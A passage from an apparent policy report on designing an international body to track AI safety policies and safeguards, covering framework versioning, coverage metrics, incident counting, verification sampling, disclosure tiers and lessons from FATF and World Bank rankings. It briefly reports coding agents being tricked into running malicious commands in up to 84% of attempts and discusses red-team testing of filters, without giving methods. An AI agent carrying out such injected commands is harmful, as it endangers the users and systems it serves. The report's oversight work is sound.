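Conditions can also weaken a promise. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) found that the leading frameworks contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment without the required safeguards. But Mengesha noted that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them, and called this a relaxation.

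The tracker should keep a dated copy of every version of a policy, compare each version with the previous one clause by clause, and mark each promise as new, unchanged, weakened or removed. For each promise, it should record what triggers it, what the company will then do, who decides, and any exceptions. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and governments would file standardised, time-stamped plans for specified emergencies. If companies filed their ordinary safety commitments in the same way, comparing versions would take much less work.

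### Counting developers and counting use

In an invented example, 12 of 30 developers of advanced AI have a safety framework, so coverage by number of developers is 12 ÷ 30 = 40%. If those 12 supply the products behind 90% of all use, coverage by use is 90%. Both figures are correct, and a company lobbying against regulation would quote the higher one.

| Fact about the developer | Developers | Share of the 30 | Share of use |
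|---|---|---|---|
| Has a framework | 12 | 40% | 90% |
| Framework includes a promise to pause | 6 | 20% | 60% |
| Outsiders have confirmed that it ran the promised tests | 4 | 13% | 35% |

If a developer with 25% of all use deletes its promise to pause, the first row stays the same, but the second row falls from six developers to five and from 60% of use to 35%. The tracker should publish such figures for individual promises, because a developer can remove the most important promise from its framework and still have a framework.

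Like population weighting, the share of use is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because one of the 18 developers without a framework may have a very capable model. Shares of use are also estimates, since nobody can count everything people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and companies may not disclose how much they use their models internally.

### Scoring the law and its results separately

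Governments that fight money laundering have long had to deal with laws that are passed but not put into practice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body with 39 members, sets standards for these governments in 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are. Teams with experts from other countries then evaluate each country.

FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022) requires two separate judgements. For technical compliance, evaluators check whether a country's laws and regulations meet each of the 40 recommendations, and rate the country on each one from "compliant" to "non-compliant". For effectiveness, they judge whether the country achieves 11 outcomes in practice, given the risks it faces. According to a guide by the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission, a "substantial" rating means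 that the country largely achieves an outcome, and a "moderate" rating means that it still needs major improvements.

Countries have scored much higher for their laws than for how well those laws work. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries evaluated had only low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks, lawyers, estate agents and other businesses to prevent money laundering. On anonymous shell companies, which criminals often use to hide money, 52% had adequate laws but only 9% were substantially effective. FATF blamed many countries' "tick box" approach to passing laws.

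Part of the gap comes from timing. FATF updated the legal scores where countries had improved their laws after an evaluation, but took the effectiveness scores from the original evaluations. If a country had since passed a good law and enforced it well, its scores would reflect the law but not the enforcement. FATF also notes that some governments had not had time to put new policies into practice. Even so, timing alone probably doesn't explain a difference between 52% and 9%.

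An AI tracker could use the same two scores. For California's SB 53, the legal score would cover whether the text requires large developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The effectiveness score would cover whether developers run the tests they promised, act on bad results and avoid retaliating against whistleblowers. Readers would learn little from the legal score alone, because AI laws lack the kind of research that supports WHO's grades for tobacco policies.

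FATF's method has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it relies on 40 recommendations that its countries agreed on beforehand, and governments have no equivalent list for AI. Until they agree on one, evaluators would have to judge each law against its own stated aims, which would favor laws with modest aims. Second, it is slow. Earlier rounds took about ten years on average, and the current one should take six. An AI body could update the legal scores every year and examine two or three outcomes in depth each time, starting with those where a failure would do the most damage.

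### Which comparisons could show an effect

FATF's effectiveness scores are still expert judgements about how well a system works, and they don't measure how much more money criminals would have laundered without that system. Such effects are even harder to estimate for AI, and the UN Panel found that hardly anyone measures the real-world effects of governance instruments.

A policy's effect is hard to isolate because much else changes at the same time. If incidents fall after a law takes effect, the cause may be a better model released the same month. Companies also prepare for a law before it applies, so the period before its start date is a poor baseline. And a new duty to report incidents can increase the number recorded even when actual harm falls.

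Laws against intimate deepfakes offer one of the better opportunities, because American states adopted them at different times. By the end of 2024, 25 states had laws protecting everyone and five more protected only minors, according to Stanford HAI. Suppose surveys in states with a new law find 20 victims per 10,000 teenagers before it and 22 afterwards. In states without a law, the figure rises from 20 to 30. These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

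estimated effect = (22 − 20) − (30 − 20) = −8 victims per 10,000 teenagers

The comparison with other states suggests that the law prevented eight cases per 10,000, assuming both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Comparing only the figures from before and after the law would suggest that it had failed. Surveys are better than police reports here because a new law may encourage more victims to come forward.

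Such opportunities can disappear quickly. In May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act made sharing these images without consent a crime throughout the country. Researchers who had not collected figures by then could no longer compare states that had such a law with states that had none. The monitoring body should start collecting data as soon as a legislature adopts an AI law, rather than when the law takes effect.

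Laws on the most advanced models are harder to study because a few companies sell the same products almost everywhere. A developer that writes a framework for California will probably use it in Texas too, so researchers can't use Texas as a comparison. They could instead compare developers just above and just below a law's revenue threshold, but there may be only two or three on each side. A regulator that can't inspect every company at once could choose at random which to inspect first, then see whether those companies fix more problems than the ones still waiting.

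Withdrawn commitments can also help show whether a policy had any effect. If a company drops a commitment and then shortens the several weeks it used to leave between safety tests and release, the commitment may have been slowing it down. If nothing changes, the commitment may have had little practical effect, or the company may never have faced a situation where it mattered.

If a statistical comparison isn't possible, evaluators can trace a single decision. They would need to show that a law led a company to run a test, that the test found a serious problem, and that the company delayed or changed the product as a result. They should also ask what the company had planned before the law existed. One well-documented case cannot show how much harm a law prevents overall, but it is better evidence than a list of 12 frameworks. Until somebody finds such a case or completes a comparison, the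 tracker should list the law's effect as "unknown".

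## Collecting the data and checking it

Governments publish their laws, but companies hold most of the information about safeguards and release only part of it. The founders of a tracking body have to decide who will gather this information, who will analyse it, and how to check that it is true.

### Four ways to divide the work

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University described four arrangements that international bodies already use to monitor risks, in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*:

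| Arrangement | Who collects the data | Who analyses the data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN, for the whole world | IPCC |
| Country assessments | UN | UN, for each country | Classification of food insecurity, used to warn of famine |
| National reports | Each country | Each country, after which the UN combines the results | WHO's monitoring of epidemic risks |
| Shared data | UN | Each country | World Bank's climate data portal |

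Safeguards are best assessed globally, because developers usually sell the same model in many countries and one good team can test it for everyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. National testers could still help by writing attacks in their own languages, since filters often work worse outside English.

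Policies are better suited to national reports. Officials in Chile are more likely than a UN analyst in New York to know whether the country's labour inspectors have ever enforced a rule on hiring software. But Fournier-Tombs warns that national reports vary in quality and are often late or incomplete. The tracker could therefore have an outside observatory assess a few countries each year. Fournier-Tombs suggests that the OECD or UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, could expand their existing observatories to do this for the UN Panel.

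The body should also publish its raw data wherever it can, so that a government too poor to collect data can at least analyse it. All four arrangements divide the work between the UN and governments, but for safeguards the body also has to get information from companies.

### The minimum data for each cycle

A tracker could work with just seven kinds of data. The table shows how much of each is public and the main duties to disclose it, as of December 2026.

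| Data | Who holds it | Public? | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on each model | Developers | Partly | California: published framework. EU: report to the European Commission |
| Test results and conditions | Developers, government institutes, outside testers | Selected results | California: published summaries. EU: fuller results, sent to the Commission |
| Incidents | Developers, victims, police | Mainly those that reach the press | California and EU: serious incidents, reported to the authorities |
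| Usage | Developers, cloud companies | Occasional totals | No general duty |
| Safety staff and spending | Developers | Rarely | No general duty |
| Policy texts | Governments, companies | Mostly | Governments publish their laws. California: large developers publish their frameworks |
| Enforcement actions | Regulators, courts | Final decisions usually, open investigations often not | Depends on the country |

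The body needs usage figures to interpret almost all its other data. If recorded incidents rise by half while the number of users doubles, incidents per user have fallen by a quarter (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75). Companies are reluctant to give competitors exact figures, but a range such as "10 to 50 million weekly users" would often be enough.

Staffing and spending are the weakest of the seven. They measure effort rather than results, and a company can double the reported size of its safety team by giving existing engineers a new title. The body should ask for them mainly to help explain changes in other figures, and should define them strictly, for example by counting only full-time staff who spend most of their hours on safety.

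### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

The closest thing to an international reporting form for AI companies is a questionnaire run by the OECD. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, and then asked the OECD to monitor how companies apply it. The OECD tested the questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it in February 2025. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD stresses that being listed is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

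The first version of the HAIP questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 organisations had answered by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Respondents included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but also consultancies and three firms with fewer than ten employees.

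The OECD found that larger developers tend to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focus on specific risks and inform clients through contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). This finding is plausible, but it relies on the companies' own accounts.

Bogen and colleagues read all the submissions, surveyed the AI community and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found the answers informative but mostly general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes without giving error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and ten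 covered both. Some large developers answered with links to their own web pages, which they can change at any time, so later readers may not see the original answers.

The questionnaire was partly at fault, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encourages respondents to answer yes and add little else. The OECD also publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name, so a company can't explain a weakness confidentially in its answers.

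The OECD launched a simpler second version in May 2026, with separate questions for developers and for companies that use other firms' models. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for explanation, so answers can be counted. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school (OECD, 2026). Anthropic and Google had not pledged, but could still report later. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

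The first counts, in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, concern AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems the agent can reach. The figure of eight is more useful to a tracker because it shows a specific gap among organisations that chose to report.

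Neither percentage applies to the whole industry. Suppose 100 organisations deployed agents and only these 26 reported. The true share would be 20% if none of the other 74 had specific practices, and 94% (20 + 74 out of 100) if all of them did. A tracker should publish this range next to the 77%, or at least the number of organisations that did not answer.

### What the law obliges developers to disclose

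California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose information they might not volunteer. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft and govern internal use of their models. They must review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review.

They also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, as the National Law Review explains. All developers of frontier models, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

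Developers' summaries are valuable because outsiders cannot test a model that never leaves the company. But developers submit these summaries and the incident reports confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). The law exempts both from public records requests. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents, so a tracker will see totals but not which safeguard failed at which company.

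The law also lets developers decide much of what they disclose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits, according to another Assembly analysis, but the legislature dropped this requirement before passing the law. Disinformation and discrimination don't count as catastrophic risks under the law (CalMatters, 2025), so a tracker needs other sources for most everyday harms. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold, however capable those models are.

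New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Different forms in the three states could make their reports harder to compare, unless the states agree on common definitions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, covering its risks, tests and safeguards. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They only have to publish summaries when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so most of the detail stays with the AI Office. The reports may also be hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues note that the code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risks but does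 not define them, and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

A legal duty does not guarantee full reporting. Australian federal agencies must report significant cyber incidents to the country's signals intelligence agency. In 2024–25, only 35% reported at least half of the incidents they observed, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. Yet 62% said they told their executives about at least 80% of incidents, so many agencies evidently knew about incidents they did not report. Some of these were probably too minor to require reporting. AI companies have the same room for judgement when they decide whether an incident is "critical", and they have more money at stake.

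### Counting incidents

Public incident databases mostly depend on journalists. The OECD counts AI incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) in news reports. Its monthly count rose from an average of 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. The separate AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Shadow AI Watch.

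At 324 events a month, the OECD would count almost 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database. The two use different definitions and methods, so neither total measures how often AI went wrong. The rise in both is evidence that more cases are reaching the public, but more use of AI and more interest from reporters could each explain part of it. In survey data that Shadow AI Watch cites, the share of organisations reporting at least one AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025.

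A tracker can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose companies report 60 serious incidents to regulators, journalists find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Journalists therefore found a third of the incidents that companies reported (20 ÷ 60). If they also found a third of all incidents, the total is:

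estimated incidents = 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents (60 + 40 − 20), so about 40 of the estimated 120 are missing from both. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. A spectacular failure will probably appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Because the companies' reports are confidential, regulators would have to do the matching, but they could give the tracker the three totals without revealing any names.

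### Results from government institutes

Company reports usually lack failure rates from tests that the developer did not run, but government institutes can supply them. The UK AI Security Institute has had access to models before their release and has tested some with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not do.

But the British institute depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, and it chooses what to publish. Its Frontier AI Trends Report compared how long two unnamed systems withstood attack. The comparison shows progress at the frontier, but a tracker can't enter an unnamed system in a table of safeguards by model. The body should ask the institutes for a small, fixed set of results on named models every year, including the test conditions, and for a list of the models they could not test.

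### Why information is missing, and how to obtain more of it

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A precise description of a filter could help a competitor copy it or an attacker get past it. Pouget and colleagues add that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest can influence which data companies choose to share. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the best three results, the published numbers may all be correct but still give a false overall picture.

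Confidential submission solves part of this problem. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues supported several levels of disclosure, with general findings for the public and sensitive details only for trusted technical bodies. For example, the public might learn that testers needed between 10 and 50 hours to defeat a safeguard against biological misuse, while a few cleared evaluators would see the successful attacks. The body should set these levels in advance, because companies could otherwise mark any embarrassing result as sensitive.

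Publishing only totals to keep each company's figures confidential is harder in AI than in most industries because there are so few leading developers. If the body publishes the combined safety spending of two companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Statistical offices often refuse to publish a total that has fewer than three contributors or comes mostly from one company. Under that rule, the body would often have to withhold its totals. It could instead publish a range for each company, if the companies agree.

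A standard form would help reduce selective reporting. For each test, the company would give the model version, the date, the number of attempts and the result. It would also list any tests whose results it is withholding. For each safeguard, it would tick "in use", "being tried out" or "planned". Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies also state which parts of a submission have been audited, by whom, when, and what the auditors found. Companies should paste their answers into the form instead of linking to web pages.

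Countries without enough staff need a shorter form and paid help. The body could fill in the public facts about their laws itself and ask officials only to correct mistakes and add enforcement figures. It should fund this work from its core budget. If it relies on donors, the countries that most need help will drop out of the data whenever a donor stops funding it.

Evaluators also need access that doesn't expose the company to theft. They could work through a restricted connection or on the company's premises, without being able to copy the model. The company should not be able to choose only friendly evaluators. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random, and participants in their workshop argued that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

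Outside researchers also face legal risks, because a company's terms of service may forbid the attacks they need to try. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects firms with security researchers, introduced a standard promise for firms to adopt. A firm that adopts it agrees not to sue people who test its AI systems in good faith and gives them limited exemptions from its terms of service, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). The promise covers only systems the firm owns or controls. A tracker could record which developers have made such a promise, since this is public and easy to check.

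### Checking what companies report

Checking should start with the documents, because that takes little effort. Staff can compare a company's form with last year's form, its Californian framework, the documentation for its models and its sales material. If the company states on the form that every model has an output filter but offers business customers a version without one, staff should ask for an explanation. AI tools can search for such contradictions, as long as a person reads the passages before anyone writes to the company. Consistency is weak evidence, however, because a company can repeat the same false claim in every document.

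Outside reviewers should then examine the evidence behind the most important answers. When WHO's evaluators did this for epidemic readiness, they gave countries lower scores than the governments had given themselves. For AI, reviewers could label each answer "company statement only", "documents seen" or "confirmed by testing". Readers would then know to put less confidence in an untested claim about staff training than in a claim about a filter that outsiders have tried to bypass.

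The body can't retest everything, so it should repeat measurements on a random sample. It should draw the sample after companies have submitted their forms, so that they can't prepare only the products they know it will test. The chance of finding at least one false claim is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false claims)^(number of claims checked)

If 10% of claims are false, checking 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20). If only 2% are false, the chance drops to 33%, and the body would need about 105 checks to get back to 88%. Because a small sample can easily miss false claims when they are rare, even though it usually reveals widespread exaggeration, the body needs to check every claim about the most dangerous capabilities.

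Testers can also use the sample to correct the overall figures. Suppose companies report a working filter on 80% of models, and testers check 20 of those models and find one in only 15. The best estimate of real coverage is then 60% (80% × 15 ÷ 20), assuming that the models reported as having no filter have none. Testers should use ordinary customer accounts where the law and the terms of use allow it, because a company could give known evaluators a better-protected version.

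Only people inside the company know some facts, such as whether managers ignored a bad test result. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a concealed failure may not qualify for this protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The European AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025.

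An international body can't stop an employer from dismissing someone for sending a tip. It could offer a secure channel and refer people to lawyers, but it should tell them plainly that their legal protection depends on where they work. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop recommended a trusted third party outside government and industry, and pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots and others report dangerous situations to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The tracker should investigate a single tip before relying on it, since employees can be mistaken or have a grudge.

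### What a body without legal powers can find out

An international body can learn a lot even if it has no right to demand documents. It can read laws, court decisions and company promises. It can test public products by attacking them without the developer's help, much as scientists detected unreported CFC-11 emissions without entering a factory. It can also name developers that refuse to answer its yearly questions. This will matter to those developers if large customers and governments consider the answers when choosing a supplier.

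The body is unlikely to find out on its own what happens inside a company. An outsider can show that a chatbot's filter fails, but not whether the developer knew this before release. A company may promise a test in its published framework, but the body can't tell whether anyone ran it unless the company, an evaluator or an employee provides evidence. Thefts of model weights, near misses during training and the use of unreleased models for research may leave no public trace.

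Governments could fill some of these gaps by sharing what they collect under their legal powers. California could tell the tracker how many companies filed summaries on time and how many reported incidents involved an internal model, without passing on any company's report. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that the way the state implements its law will affect AI governance around the world. On 18 November 2026, California recommended safety and security standards and ongoing oversight requirements for developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. If these become law, the state will have more to share, but it will need clear legal authority to share it with an international body. The founders should negotiate data-sharing agreements with California and the European Commission before they design the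 first questionnaire, so that they know which questions they still have to ask companies.

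## Publishing the findings and judging whether they are used

Once the body has checked its data, it has to word each result so that a minister can repeat it accurately.

### What a finding should contain

"Safeguards against biological misuse have improved" is a poor finding because it leaves out the size of the improvement, the period it covers and the evidence for it. A better version, with invented figures, would be: "Between February 2027 and February 2028, the share of skilled testers who got past the filters within 40 hours fell from 44% to 26%. The filters have likely (66–100% probability) improved, but two of nine reviewers think the second group of testers was less skilled." This version gives readers the indicator, the change, the confidence level, the reviewers' disagreement and the dates of the evidence.

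Published findings often lack some of these. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that attackers had tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in "up to 84%" of attempts. Readers learn the worst result, but not the typical one or whether results had been worse a year earlier. The Panel handled disagreement better in its findings on jobs. It cited an American study that found a relative decline of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, alongside Danish data that showed almost no effect. The Panel attributed the difference to the two countries' institutions. The studies' methods might also explain it, so a monitoring body should say which explanations its experts considered and how many favoured each.

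The date of the evidence matters more than the date of publication. The Panel described some older results on AI agents' research skills as a lower bound, because the agents had improved since. Older test results for safeguards may overstate or understate how well they work now, because both attacks and filters may have improved since the test.

### How readers misread words for probability

IPCC authors use fixed terms for probability. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. They rate confidence separately, from very low to very high. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from this system because it lets authors report disagreement without forcing a consensus.

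Most readers don't understand terms like "very likely" as the authors intend. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had meant. The answers were too close to 50%. Even when readers could consult the IPCC's definitions, they took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" much more than 10%. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). Printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)", made the answers more accurate but did not remove the error.

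Michael Smithson and colleagues showed in *Never Say "Not"* (2012) that negative probability terms cause more problems than positive ones. A tracker should therefore write that a filter is "likely (66–100%) to hold" rather than "unlikely to fail".

Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust very little, while describing the uncertainty only in words reduced it somewhat more.

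Confidence labels can also make a weak statement look scientific. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a group of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after the IPCC admitted it had wrongly predicted that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The council criticised IPCC authors for attaching "high confidence" to vague statements with little evidence behind them. An AI body could make the same mistake with a sentence such as "filters will face growing pressure", which hardly any event could disprove. It should give confidence labels only to claims that could turn out to be wrong.

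### A sample page

The sample below uses the two records from the list of measures, which cover filters against biological misuse and California's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework. All the values are invented. For the filters, ten testers attacked each of five systems.

| | T-001: Output filters against biological misuse | P-001: Legal duty to publish a frontier safety framework |
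|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Testers who got past the filter within 40 hours | Developers under the law that published results for every test they had promised |
| Last year, as first published | 20 of 50 (40%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Last year, revised | 22 of 50 (44%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Reason for the revision | Regrading found two harmful answers that the first graders had missed | One developer turned out to be below the revenue threshold |
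| This year | 13 of 50 (26%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Confidence | Likely (66–100%) that the filters have improved | High confidence in the count, very low confidence that the law caused the change |
| Disagreement | Two of nine reviewers think this year's testers were less skilled | Three of nine reviewers find one developer's results too vague to count |
| Date of the evidence | Tests from 1 to 28 February | Documents published by 31 January |
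| Withheld | The 13 successful attacks, which two outside reviewers have seen | Nothing |

Someone who compared the two annual reports without seeing the revision would calculate a fall of 14 percentage points for the filters. With the same grading in both years, the fall is 18 points. Chance alone gives that difference a margin of error of about 18 points:

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 50 + 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.18

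"Likely" is a safer label for the improvement than "very likely", because testers who attack the same system may find the same weakness, so the 50 results contain less information than 50 independent results would. If all 50 were independent, the body could say "very likely", since chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall.

The disagreement matters even more for the policy. If the three sceptical reviewers are right, only four of nine developers (44%) met the standard, almost the same share as last year's 43%.

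### What to withhold, and how to admit it

The body should not publish working attacks, the private questions in its tests, or details that would help someone turn a chatbot's partial answer into a weapon. It can nearly always publish how often attacks succeed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The body could likewise tell the developer at once and publish the attack's success rate after 90 days, but keep the attack itself secret for longer if it could still cause serious harm.

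Waiting to publish achieves less for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The body should still report that the protection fails, since companies that build products on the model need to know.

Whether to name the weakest product is a harder decision, because naming it helps customers avoid it and attackers choose it. But never naming it would protect the most careless developer. For most harms, the body should name the product once the 90 days are over. For biological weapons, it could publish only a broad range and give the exact figure to governments and the developer.

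The body needs a secure way to share hazardous details before it receives its first dangerous result. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key methods out of studies on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. The board changed its mind three months later, and both studies appeared in full. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the missing methods only to the scientists who needed them.

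When the body withholds information, it should publish a short notice stating what kind, why, who has checked it and when the body will reconsider. The notice should also say whether the outside reviewers who saw everything agree with the published score. A yearly count of these notices would let readers see if the body was withholding too much. If the share of findings with missing details rose from 5% to 30%, for example, readers would have reason to ask whether the body was protecting companies rather than the public.

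### Evidence that ratings change laws

Some of the best evidence on whether published scores influence governments comes from the fight against human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has rated other countries' efforts every year, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. *Politics by Number*, a 2015 article by Kelley and Simmons, tested whether these ratings led governments to criminalize all forms of trafficking.

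Kelley and Simmons used data from 2000 to 2011. The State Department rated only 79 countries at first, and until 2009 it included a country only if it had reliable information on a significant number of cases. They could therefore compare rated countries with unrated ones. They took account of civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, the laws of neighbouring countries, and whether a country had ratified the UN's anti-trafficking protocol.

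| Status in the previous year | Chance of criminalising trafficking in a given year, compared with unrated countries |
|---|---|
| Any rating | 3.6–3.9 times as high |
| Tier 1 | 2.6–3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7–1.9 times (weak evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6–4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2–8.2 times |

Falling to the watch list or below for the first time roughly doubled a country's chance of passing a law in the third year afterwards. The amount of American aid had little effect by itself.

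The State Department did not choose countries at random, so it might have criticised governments that were about to act anyway. Kelley and Simmons found little sign of this. The countries with poor ratings tended to have more corruption and a weaker rule of law, which should make reform less likely. The main results also held when they excluded EU countries, and when they excluded the first four years of ratings. But Kelley and Simmons acknowledged that their statistics could not prove causation.

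Kelley and Simmons also measured laws, not the number of victims. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Assess Human Trafficking in Asia* says the State Department's ratings have the same limitation, because they judge governments' efforts and do not use studies of how common trafficking is. The ratings also came from the world's most powerful state, and Kelley and Simmons left open whether ratings by an international organisation would work as well.

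Ratings attract attention partly because anyone can compare two grades in seconds, while the reports behind them can take weeks to read. Kelley and Simmons describe three ways this attention puts pressure on governments. Campaigners and voters can use a bad grade against the government, investors and foreign partners may respond to it, and officials care about their reputations. Pakistan's interior ministry, for example, credited its minister in a press release with getting the country off the watch list. The head of safety at an AI company might care about a grade for similar reasons.

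This influence depends on people believing the grades. In the Solidarity Center's *Advocates Worry About Trump Administration's Human Trafficking Report*, Neha Misra of the labour rights group said that a place on the watch list or in Tier 3 used to embarrass governments, but that the pressure disappears if the rankings stop meaning anything. Reuters reported in 2015 that the State Department's trafficking experts disagreed with its diplomats over 17 countries' ratings that year and prevailed in only three cases.

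### How the World Bank lost control of Doing Business

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank published Doing Business, a yearly comparison of business regulations that eventually covered 190 economies. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that governments responded to the ranking with reforms, and that it influenced professional investors in an experiment.

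India's government aimed for the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank measured conditions in India only in Mumbai and Delhi, so a reform made only in Kolkata could not improve the country's rank. A government that concentrates on the two measured cities breaks no rule, but its score improves faster than conditions in the country as a whole. Similarly, if AI tests were only in English, a company could improve its score by strengthening its filters only in English.

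The Bank's own staff also changed data improperly. After employees reported irregularities, the Bank suspended the ranking in August 2020. Its review found that China should have been 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's result while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, including China. The firm named Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, who rejected the findings. It also found that staff had altered data for the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for advice, replaced Jordan as the most improved country. The Bank ended Doing Business the day it released the firm's report.

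The World Bank published its methods for Doing Business, but staff still manipulated the results by changing individual data points before publication. A tracking body should therefore keep a permanent log of every change to a score, with the time, the person responsible and the reason, and let outside auditors read all of it. It should also publish the raw data, apart from dangerous details, so that others can recalculate the scores. Business Ready, the Bank's replacement for Doing Business, publishes detailed data that outsiders can use to reproduce its results.

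People who score a government or company should not also advise it. A panel of economists who reviewed the World Bank's Doing Business report in 2021 wanted the Bank to stop selling governments advice on improving their scores. An AI body will face a milder form of this conflict of interest if it helps poorer countries fill in their forms. Staff who help should not take part in scoring, and those who raise money from a government should have no access to its draft score. A government may still need to correct factual errors before publication, but it should do so in writing, and the body should publish the exchange.

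The body should also avoid an overall ranking. Changes to a few data points caused China's seven-place difference, and small errors would matter at least as much in a ranking of AI companies. Kelley and Simmons's results suggest that a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct can create pressure without a ranking. The body could list developers whose most capable models had no outside test in the past year. A company could leave this list only by arranging a test, whereas it could rise in a ranking because a competitor got worse.

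### Who has used the two AI reports

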